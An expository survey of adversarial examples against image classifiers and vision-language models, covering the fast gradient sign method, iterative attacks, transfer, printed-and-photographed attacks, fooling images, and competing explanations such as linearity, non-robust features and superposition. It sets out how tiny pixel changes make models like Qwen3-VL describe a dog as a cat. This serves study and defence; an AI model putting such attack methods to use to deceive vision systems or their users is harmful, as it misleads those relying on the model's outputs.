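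A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance it may behave almost as if it were. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost that training tries to reduce, where θ stands for the network's internal numbers and y for the correct label. The cost is high when the network assigns little probability to y. For a small change η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ

The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the cost rises with each input. It takes the place of w in the linear case, so the same reasoning gives the change that raises the cost most within the budget:

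η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the gradient in a single pass, whereas the 2013 search took many steps. The approximation can fail if the gradient changes much between x and x + η, so the method doesn't guarantee that the network will make an error.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified it as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then changed the pixel values by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's number scale is about the smallest brightness step an ordinary 8-bit image can store, and the network classified the image as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Small changes can also reverse a nearly certain answer. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), the OverFeat network labeled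 one picture "agama", a kind of lizard, with a probability of 0.99. After a change of one brightness step, it labeled the picture "rock crab" with a probability of 0.93, and the probability of "agama" fell to 0.00006.

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

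| Model and pictures | ε | Error rate under attack | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The pixel changes allowed here are far larger than in the panda picture. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see it but still read the digits easily, because nearly every pixel in MNIST is either ink or blank paper. The table shows that the models made confident mistakes on legible pictures, but it doesn't show that invisible changes would have been enough to cause them.

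For ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception-v3 on all 50,000 validation pictures with much smaller budgets. The fast method cut its accuracy by about half with a change of only 2/255. They also tried taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

x ← clip(x + α·sign(∇ₓJ))

α is the size of a step, and "clip" sets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. A variant altered each picture towards the class the network had rated least likely, so that the network might label a dog as an aeroplane. This variant caused errors on most pictures even when ε was fairly small, whereas the network still classified many pictures correctly after one large step.

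### Transfer between models

An attacker needs the model's internal numbers to compute a gradient. But a picture built to fool one model often fools another. Researchers call this transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third on the other. Then they altered test digits until the first network got all of them wrong, and tested the other two on the same altered digits.

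| Change to the digits | Network with the same training half | Network with the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network (about 0.06) | 26.2% wrong | 5.9% wrong |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% wrong | 2.4% wrong |
| The first change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% wrong | 43% wrong |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% wrong | 2.7% wrong |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to the other two networks, although they still did more damage than noise. When enlarged by about 60%, they fooled both networks far more often, including the one that shared no training digits with the first. An attacker who doesn't know the target network can therefore partly compensate with a larger change.

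Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues built altered digits with a maxout network and gave them to a plain softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random wrong guesses would match about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the models agreed because training on the same task produces similar weights, which is one of several competing explanations.

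Combining several networks gives little protection against these attacks, because changes that fool one network often fool others, although ensembles coped best with ordinary shifts in the calibration tests by Ovadia and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and attacked the ensemble on MNIST with a budget of 0.25. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the pictures when the attack targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

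### Changes that survive printing and photographing

In these experiments, the researchers fed the altered pixel values straight into the network. Someone trying to fool a camera has less control, because the lens, the light and the sensor all change the pixels. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether an attack could still work after these changes. They printed clean and altered pictures side by side on an office printer, photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone, and used codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures automatically. They held the phone by hand in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page.

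They measured the damage to the attack with a destruction rate:

d = (altered pictures that the network gets right after the photograph) / (altered pictures that fooled it before)

This rate counts only pictures whose original version the network classified correctly. A rate of 0 means every altered picture still fooled the network, and a rate of 1 means none did. A large fraction of the altered pictures still fooled Inception-v3, even though Kurakin and colleagues had not adjusted them for the camera. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, pictures made with the single-step method survived especially well. This is probably because the iterative methods rely on finer patterns, which a printer and camera blur more easily.

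In a separate demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues pointed a phone app at printed pictures of a washing machine. The app recognised the clean print as a "washer" but misclassified the altered ones, which they had made without access to its model. This was a fairly easy case of transfer because the app also used a Google Inception network, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes.

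Another review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), points out that the printed pictures seemed to work only when the camera was right in front of them and the light, distance and angle varied little. Ordinary image processing can also undo a very small change. In the JPEG study, OverFeat again classified the altered lizard picture as "agama" after compression, with a probability of 0.96.

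*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing test and got a different result. The researchers printed six pictures at a time, with pixel-change budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and photographed them with an iPhone 13 Pro. Printing destroyed the changes made by standard attacks, and the network classified the pictures correctly. The researchers then designed the changes using the network's predictions on the photographed prints, and its accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. These changes did poorly at fooling the network when the researchers gave it the digital pictures instead of photographs of prints.

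The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the equipment differed and the later test used few pictures. An ordinary attack's success may depend on the printer and camera used. An attacker who can include both in the calculation has a much better chance of succeeding.

Other attacks make visible changes. Kurakin and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack in which researchers changed only the pixels on a pair of printed glasses frames, but changed them by a large amount. The 2018 survey also records one group's claim that altered pictures would not be a problem for self-driving cars, because a car's distance and angle to an object keep changing. But another group then altered road signs in ways that fooled sign classifiers at high rates in drive-by tests, and a third made solid 3D-printed objects that fooled a network.

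### Images that mean nothing to people

An adversarial example starts with a real picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did not start from one and searched for any image that a network would label with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored image, changes it at random and measures the network's confidence in every class. If the new image scores higher than the stored image for a class, it replaces that image.

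The researchers had hoped that the winning images would look like the objects. On MNIST, the images looked like television static, but within 50 generations the network labelled them as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

The algorithm had less success on ImageNet. When it changed each pixel independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images with 99% or more. A second version used a small formula to compute each pixel from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. After 5,000 generations, its median confidence reached 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs. A person who doesn't know the label can't recognize most of these images.

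Someone who knows the label can often find some feature of the object in the image. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one such pattern, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. A network that relied on an object's overall structure should have become less confident with each extra copy, because a photograph rarely contains dozens of copies of the same part. The result fits the later finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape.

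Fooling images also transfer between networks, though not always. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seed gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved to fool one of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about 20%.

Engineers could add fooling images to the training set as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues did this on MNIST, then evolved new images against the retrained network. After 15 rounds of evolving and retraining, the algorithm was still finding images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the extra class. It had apparently learned to recognise the generator's style, which would not help against meaningless images of another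 kind.

Random noise can get a confident label without evolution if any label will do. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of pure random noise and gave them to a maxout network trained on MNIST. For 98.35% of them, the network assigned more than half of its probability to a single digit, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. It called 45.3% of these noise images a 5 and none of them an 8. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) found that even networks trained to resist small pixel changes give near-certain labels to noise once an attacker adjusts it.

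### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and the region for "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a confident label even if it is nowhere near a real starfish. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a precise version of this for ReLU networks, a very common type.

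A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t), so it passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat borders and applies one such formula in each.

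Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one of them can't come back to it. There are only finitely many, so the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score of each class k is

fₖ(αx) = α·(vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the highest value of vₖ·x, the gap between the best class and every other class grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. The theorem needs only a weak condition, that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in the same region. It then holds for almost every direction x.

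Suppose that in the last region the score for "cat" is 3α and the score for "dog" is 2α + 1. At α = 1 the scores are equal and each class gets 50%. At α = 5 the gap is 4 and the confidence in "cat" is 98.2%. At α = 10 the gap is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%, whatever the input shows.

Temperature scaling can't prevent this. If it divides the scores by 2, the network reaches 99.99% at α = 19 instead of α = 10. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the confidence is high.

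The result depends on the type of network. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by its distance from stored examples, using terms that shrink towards zero as the distance grows. Far from all the examples, all K classes score near zero, so each gets a probability of about 1/K. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same contrast in practice. A simple RBF network got 55.4% of their altered MNIST digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, it did not generalise well, and they had great difficulty training deeper versions.

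The theorem covers only inputs that can grow without limit, but an image's pixels must stay between black and white. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on noise images, multiplying each image's pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1, which usually pushes values outside the allowed range. When they cut those values back to the range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

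The same network was also too confident on ordinary pictures that belonged to none of its classes. Its average confidence was 0.95 on its own test photographs, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on noise. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give low confidence on noise, and its average confidence on noise fell to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its average confidence was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different classes.

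### Vision-language models in 2026

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Its vision encoder turns the picture into a series of lists of numbers, called tokens, and its language model processes the tokens along with the question. Unlike the animal classifier, a vision-language model can reply that a picture shows none of the things asked about. But the language model gets all its information about the picture from the tokens, so an attacker who changes them enough can change the answer.

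Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked two open models, Qwen3-VL with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 and Qwen2.5-VL with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. They had white-box access, meaning they knew all each model's internal numbers and could compute gradients. They took pairs of pictures, such as a dog and a cat, and tried to make the model describe the first as the second. Each token corresponds to a fixed patch of the picture, so the attack adjusted the pixels of the dog picture until its tokens were as similar as possible to the cat picture's tokens at the same positions.

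Zhang and colleagues then asked the model separate questions about the altered picture. They counted a full replacement only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that there was a cat, and denied that there was a dog. These are the results for 469 pairs:

| Largest change | Qwen3-VL: confirms the new object | Qwen3-VL: full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: confirms the new object | Qwen2.5-VL: full replacement |
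|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

Many of the attacks that fell short of full replacement still misled the model. For 42.4% of the pairs at 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the new object but failed one of the other two questions. Some answers mixed the two pictures into one plausible scene. One described the cat from the second picture lying on the sunlit stone steps of the first. A person who read only that description would have no reason to suspect an attack.

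An older kind of attack, which pushes the model to name the new object in reply to one particular question, fully replaced the original object for only about 24% of pairs on Qwen3-VL. A larger budget did not raise that figure. The model often gave the desired name when asked for the main object, but its answers to other questions still referred to the original object.

Qwen3-VL was vulnerable to even smaller changes on video. With a change of one brightness step per pixel, the attack achieved full replacement in 35.9% of 128 pairs, compared with almost none for still pictures. The clips and photographs came from different collections, so the gap may not be due to video itself.

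All these figures come from conditions close to ideal for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues did not require the changes to survive compression or resizing, or to work on any other model. They don't report results for a third model, LLaVA-1.5, because the attack did not converge within the number of steps they allowed. A language model graded all the answers, and they did not check its grades against human judgement.

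How much an attacker can achieve also depends on the model and the goal. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models with access only to the vision encoder. They paired 1,000 ImageNet pictures with unrelated ones and had a small language model compare the resulting descriptions. Their smallest limit on pixel changes was 0.05, or about 13/255, so their results don't directly show the effect of changes of 4/255 or less.

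| Model | Any wrong description | The description the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Phi-3.5-Vision almost never gave the attacker's chosen description, even when the budget was quadrupled. But it was nearly as easy as the other models to push into some wrong description. Zhang and colleagues cite other attacks that degrade a model's answers without aiming for a particular wrong one, using a budget as small as 2/255.

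Neither team tested a closed commercial model, whose internal numbers outsiders can't obtain. To attack such a model, attackers have to build their pictures using an open substitute, often CLIP, and rely on those pictures also fooling the closed model. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of these attacks use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255.

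## From 2014: the rival explanations of why small changes work

The researchers who found adversarial examples in 2013 could produce them reliably but did not know why they existed. One early guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so that their errors lie in many tiny pockets throughout the space of images, with one close to every photograph. A better explanation would have to show why tiny adversarial changes fool a network when random changes of the same size do not, and why changes built for one network often fool another.

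### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable to small changes because they are too linear. Their fast gradient sign method relies on this idea, since a model that adds up weighted inputs also adds up thousands of tiny changes that all push the output the same way. Engineers design networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train.

The two theories predict different results as a change grows. If errors lie in tiny pockets, a wrong answer should appear at some sizes of change and vanish at others. If the network is nearly linear, its scores should move in straight lines and the wrong answer should persist. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving a handwritten 4 steadily along the direction of the attack. The scores clearly followed straight segments, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range. They showed this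 for only one digit, but the success of such a simple attack on whole test sets also counts against tiny pockets.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in the same way. They suggested that networks trained on one task all resemble the linear classifier that fits the same data, so an attack on one network lines up with the weights of the others. The softmax classifier is linear, so the fact that it often gave the same wrong digit as a maxout network fits this explanation. A radial basis function network is not linear, but when it and the maxout network were both wrong, it still gave the same digit 54.3% of the time. It matched the softmax classifier about as often. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even this network has a strong linear component, though they acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers. Something other than linearity, such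 as the shared training data, could also lead the models to make the same mistakes.

Linearity also doesn't explain why some models are much more sensitive than others. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that two linear classifiers with the same inputs and the same test accuracy can differ enormously. Suppose that natural pictures never vary in some direction u of length 1, so that u·x = 0 for all of them. In the MNIST digits, the outermost pixels are always blank, so brightening them is such a direction. Now add a multiple of u to the classifier's weights:

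w′ = w + k·u

The score of a natural picture is still w′·x = w·x + k·(u·x) = w·x, so no ordinary test can detect the difference. But the smallest change that turns a score into its negative has the size

2·|w·x| / ‖w′‖

which shrinks as k grows. If w has length 1 and is at right angles to u, and the score is 1, the required change is 2 when k is 0, about 0.2 when k is 10, and about 0.02 when k is 100.

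Tanay and colleagues did this to a classifier that separates 3s from 7s. As they raised k from 0 to 100, its error rate stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller changes fooled it. They then adjusted the first layer of a network that recognises house numbers. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median size of the change needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067. The original network had been fairly robust, and some of the pictures altered to fool it did look like the digit the attacker wanted. Vulnerability therefore depends heavily on weights that the training data may leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues found similar underspecification when they changed only the random seed.

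### High-dimensional geometry

One explanation is geometric: in a space with very many dimensions, most inputs can lie close to an error even if errors are rare.

Suppose each of a picture's n inputs is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also a classifier is wrong whenever w·x is greater than 2.33, where w has length 1. Since w·x follows the same bell curve, the classifier is wrong on 1% of pictures. For half of all pictures, w·x is above zero, so a change of length 2.33 or less is enough to cause an error.

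That change of 2.33 is only 0.6% of the length of a typical picture, which is about √n, or 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the weights are spread evenly over the inputs, each input changes by only 0.006 standard deviations. If the classifier is wrong on only one picture in a million, the threshold rises to 4.75, and a change of about 1.2% of a typical picture's length is still enough to cause an error in half of all pictures. A random change of length 2.33 is nearly harmless, because it typically moves w·x by only 2.33/388, or 0.006.

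Scattering the same share of errors through the space would bring them close to even more pictures. By a standard theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a given error rate puts the fewest points near errors when the errors all lie on one side of a flat border.

But neighbouring pixels in real pictures usually have similar values rather than being independent draws, so photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The theorem also covers every classifier, including a person. People mislabel some photographs, so if photographs followed this distribution, tiny changes could make people mislabel about half of them. Yet people still label adversarial examples correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, objected more generally that theories of this kind often fail to capture what happens in practice. The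 classifiers that Tanay and colleagues altered also had the same number of dimensions and the same error rate as the originals. Geometry can limit how robust any model could be, but a particular model may be far less robust than that limit.

Newer proofs concern the networks themselves and make no assumptions about how pictures are distributed. Several covered fully connected networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the strongest kind of result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture. It considers networks with random weights that choose between two classes by the sign of their output. If most of the values in an input x are not close to zero, a change of order ‖x‖/√n can reverse the answer, and a single gradient step finds such a change with a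 probability of at least 95%. This is essentially the smallest possible size, because even a random linear classifier usually needs a change of that order.

The main idea of the proof is short. With high probability, three statements hold for constants a and C:

- The output at x is at most a in size.
- The slope of the output at x is at least C.
- Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C, the slope differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

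The slope is then at least 2C/3 throughout that region. If the output is positive, following the slope downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the output becomes negative. The third statement is a proven version of what Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed, that a network behaves almost linearly over a short distance.

These networks are untrained, so their sensitivity can't come from patterns in training data. But their answers are also arbitrary, and the theorem doesn't show whether training would increase or reduce that sensitivity. The proof also requires a fixed number of layers, limits how much wider each layer can be than the one before, and assumes a smooth activation function. The smoothness assumption excludes the common ReLU unit, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for it.

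### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attributed the effect to the data. They argued that pictures contain patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the class. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change.

Their definitions make this precise for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it is correlated with the label:

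E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the training distribution. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over all allowed changes δ. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

A small example shows why training would favour such features. Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each picture. One averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The other averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow bell curves and vary independently within each class, either one alone gives 84% accuracy. The most accurate rule combines them:

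score = x₁ + 10·x₂

and is right 92% of the time. Both features have a usefulness of 0.71 after scaling. If an attacker can change each measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of the first falls to 0.57, but that of the second falls to −0.71, so it now points to the wrong class. The combined rule's accuracy drops from 92% to 44%. A rule that uses only the first measurement drops from 84% to 79%, but ordinary training would not choose it, because it is less accurate on unaltered pictures.

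Ilyas and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of feature in real pictures. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses pictures with worst-case changes. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same numbers for both. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. The features this robust network used still matched the labels, while anything left over from the unrelated picture did not. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way did well on the original test set and resisted attacks. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

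This suggested that vulnerability comes from the dataset, since ordinary training on the changed data gave a more robust network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and found that the effect was real but limited. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures and under attacks with two perturbation budgets.

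| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary training, pictures built with a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures built with an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Training on the pictures built with a robust network gave substantial protection against small changes, but almost none against changes of 8/255. Crawford and colleagues argue that the network trained on them had gone back to using non-robust features. When they built another set of pictures from that network's second-to-last layer, the new pictures looked much more like those built with an ordinary network. A dataset evidently can't force a network to use the features its makers had in mind, which weakens the claim that robustness is a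 property of the data.

The other main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports their theory much more strongly. They changed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled the picture with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat went into the new training set as "cat". To a person, the pictures looked unchanged, so the labels looked wrong.

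They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats.

| Labels of the training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
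| Altered pictures, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet groups. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

The last row, where the target follows a fixed rule, is the hardest test. When the target is random, the altered pictures may contain slight visible traces of the target class, which could account for a small part of the accuracy. Under a fixed rule, all dogs might be labelled "cat" and all cats "horse". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then label every real dog a cat and get nothing right on the test set. The new network still got 43.7% right. Crawford and colleagues repeated this version on CIFAR-10 and got 33.4%, which is also far above chance.

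Non-robust features would also explain transfer. If the patterns are in the data, networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses those patterns will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these pictures. This fits the prediction, though five designs are a small sample.

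It is less clear what these features are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many are small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on the pictures with fixed-rule labels, then tested them on pictures built to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. The networks classified 22% to 24% of the pictures correctly on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the chance rate, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance.

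Springer and colleagues also found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong class rarely transferred from an ordinary network, but did so far more often from one trained to resist very small changes. On the simplest account, in which shared non-robust features cause transfer, attacks should transfer best from the ordinary network, because it uses the most of them. Springer and colleagues concluded that different networks are most likely to share slightly robust features.

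### Superposition

Other researchers look for the cause in how a network stores its features. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, which they treat as a point in a space. Each feature is a direction in that space. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This usually works because any one picture contains only a few of the features.

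Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the cost with a formula. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be how strongly the picture activates it. The layer's output is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's real strength, and the sum is interference.

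Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of thirty other features. An ordinary picture that strongly activates two of them, at 1 each, adds 0.2 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who raises all thirty by just 0.2 adds 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that this would also explain why the changes look like noise. The features the attacker raises may have nothing to do with cats except that their directions overlap with the one for "cat".

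Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy network that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features occurred less often, the network stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when it stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training had the reverse effect and reduced the number of features the network stored.

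Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. A linear network had to squeeze the evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there were classes. They worked out the most effective attack from the overlaps between the class directions. If wᵢ is the direction for class i, an attack that pushes the answer from class j to class k should change the evidence for class i in proportion to

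wᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ)

They then ran a standard gradient attack and compared its changes with this prediction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random changes, it was 0.00.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and a gradient attack should find something close to it. A control experiment provides better evidence. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

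Stevinson and colleagues expected networks to arrange the directions of their features so that features that often occur together don't interfere. Correlations in the data would then determine the arrangement, and networks trained from different random seeds should arrive at similar ones. Even if one network's arrangement is a rotation of another's, the overlaps between features are the same, so an attack that works on one network should transfer to the other. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements varied widely and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% transferred.

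These figures come from the artificial task. For real pictures, the team trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, and narrowed the layer just before the final scores. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the scores for horse, ship and other classes. The team tested whether overlaps in the final layer predicted those shifts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The prediction worked best for badly impaired networks. The two-dimensional version got only 58.7% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. A similar pattern appeared without a narrowed layer when stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the network use fewer dimensions.

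Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and the artificial task supports this. They do not claim that it is necessary. They suggest that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so superposition may matter most in networks with limited capacity and be secondary in others.

Gorton and Lewis also tested ResNet18, a standard image network. Nobody can measure superposition directly there, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The more features a layer stores, the harder this should be. The autoencoders rebuilt layer outputs more accurately for adversarially trained ResNet18s than for an ordinary one, which suggests that the robust networks have less superposition. But the theory of non-robust features predicts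 the same result, because a network that has stopped using fragile patterns has fewer features to store.

They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. In the network's last stage, ordinary pictures activated 126 on average. A many-step attack raised this to 351, which fits the theory, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

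### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples don't appear to use features of the data. Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs, blind spots specific to one trained network. Preetum Nakkiran had shown in 2019 how to build such examples, with an attack that fools one network while keeping other copies' answers correct.

Crawford and colleagues built two kinds of adversarial example for CIFAR-10, ordinary ones and ones designed not to transfer, with changes limited to 16/255. They then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered pictures, as they had done with the training pictures. The network still gave the attacker's chosen label to 95.1% of the ordinary examples, but to only 3.9% of those designed not to transfer. It labelled 85.7% of the latter correctly again.

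They also repeated the experiment with the seemingly mislabelled pictures, using only examples built not to transfer. The new networks got 11.3% of ordinary test pictures right when the target labels were random and 7.8% when they followed a fixed rule, both close to the 10% expected by chance. These changes fooled the original network without containing anything useful about the target class, so non-robust features can't be the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted this and cited Nakkiran's examples.

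The 85.7% figure applies only to examples designed not to transfer, so it doesn't show how common bugs are in ordinary attacks. To estimate that, Crawford and colleagues measured how far each attack changed the answers of four other copies of the network, trained from different seeds. A score near 0 means the other copies' answers hardly changed, and a score of 1 means they changed as they would if the picture really had changed class. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs seem to matter mainly for the smallest changes, and larger attacks almost always work through something the copies share.

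The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still perform well when changed slightly, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to shift the features the copies shared stayed at 0.013 of the brightness range, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

### Where the accounts fit together and where they conflict

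Nearly linear behaviour is compatible with all the other explanations, because each depends on many small effects adding up. The other explanations differ on why a network is sensitive to changes in particular directions. In a random network, the sensitive directions arise by chance. In the theory of non-robust features, they come from the data, and in superposition, they arise because the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

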